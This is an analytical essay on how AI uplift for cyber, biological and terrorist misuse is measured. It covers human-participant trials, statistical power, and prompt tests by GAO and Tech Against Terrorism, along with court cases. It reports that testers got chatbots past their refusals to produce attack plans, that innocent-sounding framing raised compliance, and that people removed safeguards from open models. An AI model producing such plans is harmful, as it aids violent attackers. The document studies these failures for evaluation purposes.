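The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND, an American research institute, to measure how much AI helps less skilled hackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI chatbots, whose models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

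Participants had eight hours for three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could fairly easily have produced gaps that large.

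Aguirre and colleagues say that novices may gain more from AI than skilled people do, but they call the evidence limited. Suppose the groups with and without AI each had 40 novices and 40 technical participants, and that AI raised completion from 30% to 48% among the novices and from 60% to 65% among the technical participants. The interval for the novices' gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. The 13-point difference between the two gains would be even less certain, with an interval from about −17 to +43 points.

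Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the chatbots gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. If they're right, AI may do more to create new attackers than to improve existing ones, though most of these beginners would still have failed.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. Comparing only the people who finished also undermines the random assignment, because AI can affect who finishes. If AI helps some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times raise the AI group's average time, and the comparison understates the gain in speed.

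The models' safeguards were on during the trial. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the help available to someone who has to work around refusals. An attacker with a jailbreaking coach, like the coaches that former Boko Haram fighters described, might get more help.

RAND published these results on 28 May 2026 and largely superseded them four weeks later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that took no real knowledge of hacking to write, and stepped in only when a program got stuck. In one case, a model built on progress that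 a different model had already made on the target.

This follow-up is strong evidence of large uplift on these challenges, although it was not an uplift trial, because no novices took part. Almost nobody in the earlier control group could complete the harder chains, and a novice now needs little more than the ability to install Claude Code. The follow-up is weaker evidence about real break-ins, because nobody was defending the targets.

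### Biology trials that grade written work

Most biology trials have asked people to write a plan or answer questions, and the earliest are now mainly of historical interest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 RAND trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had chatbots from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up 64% of the time).

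OpenAI also ran a trial in 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale, and the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists appeared to gain more than the students, the reverse of the pattern in the hacking trial, which is another reason to be careful about claims that AI helps novices most.

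In 2025 Anthropic had people with little expertise write plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. It also notes that earlier trials had extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 people, and in groups that small one unusually able participant can noticeably change the ratio. A score 2.53 times as high also doesn't make a plan 2.53 times as likely to work. Anthropic reported after an earlier trial that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

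Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning trial for Amazon, on a model that was not yet public. The 527 participants, who had limited knowledge of the subject, planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only a search engine, some used the model from the start, and others planned without it and then used it to revise their plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers had decided in advance to call uplift "material" only if at least one measure showed a significant gain worth at least 10% of its scale, in both the new plans and the revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

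Setting the rule in advance stopped the researchers from choosing a convenient one afterwards, and the 10% requirement avoids alarms over trivial gains. But real uplift is easy to miss when the rule requires a gain in both new and revised plans. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain in each, and the two are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. In the chemical domain, the model improved operational parts of the revised plans, but this did not count as material. Amazon also had an interest in a demanding definition of uplift, because it wanted to release the model. The finding of no material uplift in biology is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

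Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The control group's accuracy was about 5%, or odds of 0.053 (5 to 95). Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. So accuracy with AI was roughly three and a half times the control group's, a difference of 12 or 13 percentage points. The gain is still large, though only 47 of the participants were assigned at random, and the other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

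The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. The experts couldn't use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices.

On one task, the advantage disappeared: participants with AI scored 0.53 on average, against 0.58 for the control group. Zhang and colleagues had given every human participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI would have helped. If so, AI helps an attacker much less when they already have the right document. The result is less certain because the models refused some requests and the instructions had an accidental omission.

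The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every trial include such an AI-only condition.

 

When people using a model score lower than the model does alone, they are probably asking it the wrong questions or overruling its good answers. Their uplift could therefore grow as they learn to use the model, even if the model itself doesn't change.

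AI has also helped experts. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The control group could search the web and watch videos, and the other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran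 without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no gain on its main outcome, but its results are consistent with AI doubling the success rate.

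The intermediate results look better for AI. The completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. With AI, 69% of people managed to keep cells alive and growing, compared with 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% and 63%. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

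Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models came to think the models helped less, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone who interviewed only the control group would have overestimated what the models could do.

The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had made predictions, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk, according to a post by one of the trial's senior authors for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Forecasters had expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks.

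### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

Trials that grade written answers test language models on what they do best, which is producing text. Participants can hand in a model's answer without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with AI were longer and more often arranged in explicit steps, and experts may reward that thoroughness even when they don't know who had AI. In a laboratory, participants have to carry out the instructions, including any they don't understand.

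Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. An expert may notice at a glance that cells look unhealthy, but a novice may not know there is anything to ask about. A lack of tacit knowledge was a popular explanation for the laboratory trial's weak results, but later evidence suggests it is only a partial one.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans compared participants' conversations with their laboratory notebooks. They looked at a stage of one task where people had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Many failures that had looked like poor lab technique involved the wrong materials. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them completed the task. The notebooks showed that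 many of the 56 had also requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and expect future trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable but still a prediction. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case 41% is too optimistic for everyone else.

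A long task can also hide a gain that a short one would reveal. Suppose a novice has to pass three stages, with chances of 60%, 30% and 30%. The chance of passing all three is 5.4%. If AI makes success at each stage 1.2 times as likely, that chance rises to 9.3%. AI has nearly doubled the success rate, but a trial with 150 people would probably miss a rise of about 4 percentage points.

### "Not significant" and "no effect"

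The probability that a trial will find a significant difference, if a real one of a given size exists, is its power. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.84 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the formula gives 682 people per group, and a more exact version gives about 685. The two groups together need 1,370 people, nine times as many as took part in the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million.

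A trial with 76 people per group has only about a 15% chance of detecting that rise. It can reliably detect only much larger effects, such as a rise from 10% to about 27%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the tasks were far harder than they expected. They calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

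If AI doubled the odds, the trial had a 64% chance of finding no significant effect. If AI had no effect, the chance was about 95%. Because the trial found no significant effect, someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling lowers its probability from 50% to about 22%. Experts who had expected a very large effect were right to reconsider, but the trial is weak evidence against a moderate one.

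A company that wants to show that its model adds little danger needs a different test, called an equivalence test. The researchers first choose the largest effect they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. Suppose they choose 5 percentage points, and in a trial with 200 people per group, 20 succeed without AI and 21 with it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 90% interval, which this test uses, runs from about −4.5 to +5.5 points, so the trial hasn't ruled out a gain of more than 5 points. With 2,000 people per group and the same success rates, the difference still isn't significant, but the interval runs from about −1.1 to +2.1 points, so the researchers can reasonably say that any gain is small.

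Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test whenever a trial finds no statistically significant effect. The laboratory trial would fail such a test if the limit were a doubling of the success rate.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that uplift trials should guard mainly against missing a real effect, rather than against false alarms as behavioural science usually does, because missing a model that lets someone cause a catastrophe is much worse than worrying about a harmless one. They want trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would raise safety concerns, and they want researchers to be lenient when correcting for the number of measures tested. Amazon's trial used one of the strict corrections they warn against.

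A rough calculation supports accepting a higher false-alarm rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model doubles the odds of a dangerous success, and that missing this would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a trial with 36% power and a 5% false-alarm rate has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.64 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 6.4. Accepting a 20% false-alarm rate raises the power to roughly 67% and lowers the expected loss to about 3.5.

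But a false alarm might lead a company to withhold a useful model or block legitimate questions from scientists. If researchers test 20 measures and accept a 20% false-alarm rate on each, a harmless model will set off four alarms on average, and people will learn to ignore them. If researchers can afford to recruit more participants, that is better than loosening the standard, because it reduces missed dangers without adding false alarms.

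The smallest uplift worth detecting is also a matter of judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example. With 95% power, a trial needs about 76 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 25%, but about 466 to detect one from 1% to 5%. A trial designed to detect a fivefold increase could easily miss a rise from 10% to 20%, which would double the number of successful attackers.

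### From volunteers to attackers

Even a precise trial measures uplift only for its own participants under its own conditions. The hacking and laboratory trials differ most in the time allowed and the safeguards, and neither closely matches a real attack.

| Condition | RAND's hacking trial | The laboratory trial | A real attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Novices and technical participants | Mostly undergraduates | Anyone from a curious teenager to a state-funded team |
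| Time | Eight hours | Eight weeks of part-time work | Possibly months or years |
| Safeguards | On | Safety classifiers off | On, unless the attacker evades them or downloads a model without them |
| Target or materials | Systems that nobody was defending | A laboratory with materials supplied | Defended systems, or materials the attacker has to obtain |
| AI tools | Chatbots from 2025 | Chatbots from mid-2025 | Whatever is available at the time |

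Some of these differences make trials underestimate uplift. One of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed said a person new to AI might gain little from it at first but succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Participants in the laboratory trial got four hours of training in AI, and 40% of those with the models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model find the fault in an experiment. However, the people who used the models most did no better on the cell-growing task, so more practice may not have been enough.

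Time limits can bias a result in either direction. The AI group in the laboratory trial was further along when the trial stopped, and more of them might have finished with another month. The control group might also have caught up, in which case AI would have made people faster but no more likely to succeed eventually. A determined attacker, unlike a paid volunteer, could keep working for that extra month.

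The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which made success easier for both groups than it would be for a criminal. It also meant the trial couldn't measure any help AI might give with obtaining equipment. One practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. Another, working on a cybersecurity trial, worried about whether its simulated networks were realistic, and said the uplift wouldn't matter if they weren't.

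An unrealistic task can still show whether a novice can use a model's advice at all, and random assignment still makes the comparison fair. It is harder to estimate the number of extra victims outside the trial from the size of the gain in it. That number also depends on how many people want to attack, how many would use AI, and what defenders do, none of which an uplift trial measures.

Practitioners also expected more cheating than in a medical trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Almost anyone can open a chatbot on their phone, and control participants who do so narrow the gap between the groups, hiding some of the uplift. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and asked about outside use at the end. Four of the 76 admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions, though anyone who lied would still be in the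 data.

Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have AI. Those who have it may try harder because they expect it to help, and those who don't may give up because they feel disadvantaged. This makes it harder to measure the model's abilities alone, but it matters less for predicting harm, because real attackers have expectations about AI too.

### Trials and the pace of new models

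Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The researchers gave participants GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so participants did most of the work with older models. A model can also change while keeping its name. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that one model began refusing many more requests after an update, while the team was still designing its study. Unless a company agrees to keep a fixed version available, researchers may not know exactly what they tested.

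Publication adds further delay. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that AI performance in some areas doubles every eight months. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AI agents working alone attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A model from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. A finding of little uplift can therefore become outdated quickly, while a finding of large uplift stays valid longer because the models tested rarely become less capable, though a company may add safeguards.

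The senior author, writing for METR, proposes running large trials about twice a year, with cheaper automated tests in between. That would work for a model that a company can restrict after release, but not for one that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall it.

Control groups that work without AI are also getting harder to find. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided this problem by randomly assigning people either an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Claude Fable 5. Everyone spent eight hours making the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

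That figure alone raises the "boiling frog" problem again, but keeping the task fixed offers a way around it. If three successive models each made people 1.8 times as fast as the one before, and the gains multiplied, people using the last model would work 5.8 times as fast as people using the model that preceded all three.

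## Prompt tests: investigators who asked chatbots to help plan attacks

An uplift trial takes months because people have to attempt the task. A prompt test is much quicker because researchers just grade the model's replies, but a grader who calls a reply useful is only predicting what someone could do with it.

### Four chatbots and two attacks

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US congressional auditor whose report Juelich cited, ran the most prominent prompt test in the spring of 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that GAO investigators posed as ordinary users without telling the companies. They chose the four most used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and asked two, selected at random, for help planning a mass-casualty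 bombing and the other two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid.

Every platform produced a plan in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plans named specific targets in major US cities, and three of the four suggested when to attack. Each platform also refused, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got round these safeguards with common methods. GAO withheld the prompts, the most dangerous details and which platform produced each plan.

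GAO judged the plans itself, by whether it could verify that the information was "sufficient to plan and execute an attack", and concluded that all four met that standard. The investigators did research, visited sites and interviewed experts, including a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

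The checks also found mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one platform put roads in the wrong places and that investigators found high walls that would have made another plan's targets hard to see. An attacker could discover both problems by visiting the sites. Errors in building a bomb are harder to find, and GAO checked only the parts of the plans it and its experts thought they could safely validate. An expert who says a design would explode also assumes that someone builds it correctly.

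GAO ran only one test per platform. If every such attempt has the same chance of working, four successes in four attempts make a chance below about 47% implausible, at the usual 95% confidence level. For any one platform, a single success rules out only a chance below 5%. So the exercise shows that persistent testers could get past all four companies' safeguards, but not how reliably they could do it again. *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an AI-written comparison of the news coverage from The Stochastic Parrot, says that GAO acknowledged its sample was not statistically significant, and that outlets varied in how much of this they reported.

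GAO also wrote that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms had turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This is a claim that the chatbots made planning faster. The "weeks or months" appear to be an estimate, because GAO describes no second team planning the same attacks with only a search engine.

Even if the estimate is right, planning is only part of an attack. Suppose planning takes three weeks without AI, and getting materials, building and rehearsing take another thirteen. A chatbot that cuts planning to one day shortens the whole project by about 18%. Faster planning might still matter, because it leaves the person less time to lose interest or to talk to someone who reports them.

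### More than 300 prompts

All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the test. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works on safety with each release. These replies may well be true, but a company can support them only by letting someone repeat the test.

Anthropic gave the most substantial reply. It did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, which concedes GAO's main finding. It did dispute the comparison between models, and that objection is sound. GAO gave the platforms different scenarios and tested each one once, so its results can't be used to rank them. Anthropic also said it could not verify the results, which is harder to assess from outside. ABC News reported that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, and any company that knows which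 accounts the investigators used can look up the conversations in its own logs.

According to FedScoop, Walsh said that representatives of at least one company had discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. He said they classed a third of the replies as benign, a third as refusals and others as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" he said. But the investigators still got what they were looking for.

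If the last group was also about a third, then by the company's count hardly any replies could have been harmful. A few may have been enough, or replies that looked harmless individually may have added up to a plan. In either case, the share of prompts a model handles well is a poor guide to what a persistent user can get. If a model wrongly answers only 1 harmful prompt in 100, and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because users learn from refusals, which raises their chances, and the company may close their account, which lowers them.

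### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

The London charity Tech Against Terrorism tested many more models than GAO but asked each question only once. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), its press release of 1 July, reports results from almost 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist use cases, across 27 models. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of replies, they refused at first and then supplied the content. About a third of all replies gave what the charity calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what is easy to find with a web search.

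Adam Hadley, the charity's executive director, explains the scoring in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article for a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He writes that for each prompt, the team had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person would find "in a comparable period". Graders then judged what the model's reply added to those results. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also had to consider whether the reply was accurate.

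The charity compared the replies with an actual search, which is an advantage over GAO's estimate, but the result depends on how long the search lasts. Almost any well-organised reply will look like uplift compared with ten minutes of searching, and far fewer will compared with a weekend of it. Hadley's article doesn't give a time limit, identify the graders or report whether they knew which text came from the model. It also doesn't describe an accuracy check for other topics, so a reply about avoiding the police could have counted as useful even if following it would get someone caught.

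About 43% of replies were not full refusals. Graders counted about a third of all replies as uplift, or roughly three quarters of those that were not full refusals. That share is high, given how much material about terrorist methods is already public. The models may be very good at providing uplift, or the graders may have searched only briefly and set a low bar for what counted.

The choice of models also affects the average. Twenty-three of the 27 were open-weight, and other people had already removed the safeguards from two of those, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The main finding doesn't depend on these two. Leaving them out would lower the overall uplift figure from about 32% to 27%, assuming every model got the same number of prompts and graders found everything the two supplied useful.

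Hadley calls every figure a lower bound, because the testers never followed up after a refusal. He is probably right about compliance, since GAO got past refusals by persisting. But uplift may be less than a third, because inaccurate replies or a longer search could lower that figure. The test also covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, and models may refuse the others at a different rate.

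Compliance and uplift are easy to confuse. When testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from openly harmful to innocent, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that 32% of queries produced usable information and that this "went up to 42%" with the innocent reason. But the 42% is the share of requests the models complied with, so it should be compared with the 17%.

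An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN found that chatbots helped much more often. In late 2025 its testers posed as people planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings, and the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of replies, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. In one example, ChatGPT offered campus maps to someone who had asked about violence at a school. A chatbot should not do that, but many campuses publish their maps, so ChatGPT's help probably added very little.

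### Following a fraud over several steps

Asking a chatbot a single question is a poor simulation of a crime that takes weeks. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* describes longer tasks that follow romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft through several stages. The researchers varied whether the supposed criminal was a non-technical person, a technically skilled one or an organised group. They ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models.

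Law-enforcement experts helped write the rules for scoring replies on "actionability" (whether a criminal could use the material directly in a fraud) and "information access" (whether the model had gathered or combined information better than a basic web search). Of the replies, 88.5% scored low on actionability and 67.5% scored low on information access. Only 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards.

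The two tests produced almost the same figures on whether a chatbot's reply was better than a web search. But the institute concluded that the models gave limited practical help, while Tech Against Terrorism called its own results "not acceptable".

| Test | What counted as help | Comparison with a search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Enough information to plan and execute an attack | An estimate of weeks or months | 4 plans from 4 platforms |
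| Tech Against Terrorism | Information beyond what a search finds | Searches by an AI agent | About a third of replies |
| UK AISI, information access | Information gathered better than by a basic search | Part of the scoring rules | 32.5% of replies scored above low |
| UK AISI, actionability | Material ready for use in a fraud | None | 11.5% of replies scored above low |

The two figures of one third match partly by coincidence, because the tests used different crimes, models and scales. But much of the disagreement comes from the institute's second measure. A reply can be better than a search and still leave a criminal with nearly all the work to do. Terrorism is also far more dangerous than most fraud, so the same share of helpful replies would justify more alarm.

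The institute's full paper, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), reports that a series of harmless-looking questions got more help than openly criminal requests. It also reports that a model's safeguards mattered more than its ability, since larger and newer models did not give more harmful help.

A low score on these tasks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the scores cover only information and written material, and a romance scammer most needs someone to do the chatting. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned in 2025 that automating long, trust-building conversations would let fraudsters pursue many victims at once. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested this more directly. It compared an AI agent with a human operative over seven days of conversation with people who did not expect to be talking to a machine. It found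 that models can pass as human, and that safeguards miss the misuse because each friendly message is harmless on its own. The institute's tests also left out generated images, audio and video, which can make an impersonation far more convincing.

### From an answer to an attack

Commenting on GAO's results, Hassan said a terrorist could log on and leave within 12 hours with a "concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. That fairly describes what the chatbots will write, since GAO's investigators did get such plans. To conclude that a chatbot would help a terrorist, we also need to know that its answer is correct, that the terrorist could act on it, and that they couldn't have got the same help elsewhere.

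Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 harmful requests. If 70% of the answers are correct, 20% of the people who get a correct answer can act on it, and 30% of those people had no other way to get the same help, the model gives real uplift in about 17 cases, which is far too many if the requests concern mass-casualty attacks. These percentages are invented, and the real ones would depend on each other, because someone skilled enough to use an answer is also more likely to know it already.

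GAO did the most to check whether the chatbots' answers were correct, and it needed a bomb squad commander to do so. A novice has no such adviser and can't easily tell a good plan from a faulty one. An organised group might have one. Boko Haram's AI units, for example, reportedly had bomb-makers who could advise them.

None of these tests measured whether an ordinary person could carry out the instructions. Trials with human participants do measure this, and in the laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. Simpler attacks require less skill than growing a virus, so a good answer about how to carry one out is probably more likely to lead to a successful attack.

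The alternatives include other models as well as search engines. In April 2026, officials from the US Department of Homeland Security showed members of Congress the difference between models with and without safeguards. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that the models without safeguards had answered everything, including how to make a nuclear bomb. The demonstration was good evidence that people can remove safeguards, but very poor evidence that AI would help someone build a nuclear bomb, because the main obstacle is getting the enriched uranium or plutonium, and a lawmaker watching a screen can't judge whether the physics is right.

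Hadley argues that small bits of help and encouragement add up over a long exchange, especially for someone radicalising alone. He objects that sceptics instead picture one decisive piece of information that turns a harmless person into a bomb-maker. His argument is plausible, and it is a good reason not to dismiss a reply merely because its facts are public. But his benchmark can't test it, because each exchange was one question long. He also recommends scoring a model's willingness to help separately from the uplift it gives, which would make results like his much easier to interpret.

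### Why run them anyway

Prompt tests can produce results soon after a new model is released. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, began offering its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Hadley notes that the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking abilities a week later, four days before anyone could download it. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attack code. The laboratory trial's results, by comparison, came out six months after its last session. But GAO, which ran its prompt tests in April, did not publish until November.

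A company can also dispute a volunteer's performance in a trial more easily than a reply its own model wrote. After Juelich's study of Boko Haram, Google and Anthropic said that their models are designed to reject dangerous requests. GAO's results don't contradict that statement, but they would refute any claim that the safeguards reliably stop a determined user, because one success is enough to refute it. Anthropic claims more modestly that several layers of protection lower the chance of misuse. Testing that claim takes many attempts, with and without each layer.

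Repeating a test is harder when the prompts are secret, as GAO's are. But publishing them would help attackers and let companies train their models to refuse those exact prompts without making the models safer in general. A reasonable compromise is for an outside body to hold the prompts, run them on each new model and publish only the scores. Experts could grade the replies alongside the results of a timed web search, without knowing which is which. This would cost far less than a trial, and it would test whether the replies are accurate and whether they improve on a web search, but not whether the user could act on them.

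Covert testers could also find out whether a company notices a dangerous user, and how soon. Someone who obtains a plan in 12 hours may need months to carry it out, so the police might still prevent the attack if the company alerts them within a week.

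## Court records: chat transcripts in criminal and civil cases

Evidence in court cases increasingly includes what people accused of real crimes typed to a chatbot, whereas people who run prompt tests only pretend to be criminals. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), and the true number is probably higher because much of the evidence never becomes public. Police and lawyers get the conversations by searching a phone, by ordering an AI company to hand over its logs, or by demanding them from the other side in a lawsuit. Sometimes the company reports a user on its own initiative.

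The public may first hear of a chat from a police briefing, or only after a trial. The stage of the case greatly affects how much the chat proves.

| Record | Who vouches for it | What it can establish about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Police statement | Police, usually before anyone has challenged the evidence | What the police believe they found |
| Charging document | A prosecutor or officer, sometimes under oath | That some evidence of AI use exists |
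| Guilty plea | The defendant | Usually nothing, because the plea covers only the offence |
| Finding after a trial | A judge or jury who heard both sides | Only what the verdict or the judge's reasons cover |
| Civil complaint | The person or government that is suing | What the plaintiff hopes to prove |

Prosecutors have to prove the facts that an offence's legal definition requires. For murder, these include a killing and a state of mind, but not whether a chatbot helped. When a defendant pleads guilty, he admits the required facts and the case goes straight to sentencing, so nobody cross-examines a witness about whether the chatbot's answers were useful. A trial may not settle that question either, because a jury can convict a bomber without deciding where he learned to build the bomb. A judge who sits without a jury normally gives reasons, which are a better place to look for a finding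 about AI.

When a company asks a US court to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. An early ruling that lets the case continue therefore doesn't mean the plaintiff has proved anything about the chatbot. Many lawsuits then end in a settlement, usually without any admission of fault.

### Two bombings that never reached trial

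On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier in the US Army's special forces, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people. Six days later police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

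The two statements are compatible, because McMahill was claiming use and contribution while OpenAI was disputing uplift. The evidence for use is strong, because police had Livelsberger's questions and OpenAI did not deny that he asked them. Contribution is likely but less certain. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, which cites the case, he asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A receipt from an Arizona shop, dated after the chat, would connect the answer to something he did.

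Uplift is doubtful in Livelsberger's case because he had years of military training and a search engine would have answered his question about fireworks in seconds. But OpenAI's argument that the information was already public doesn't settle whether there was uplift, because public information can still take hours to find and put together. An expert could test the argument by giving Livelsberger's questions to someone with similar training and a search engine. No criminal court will order such a test, because the only suspect is dead.

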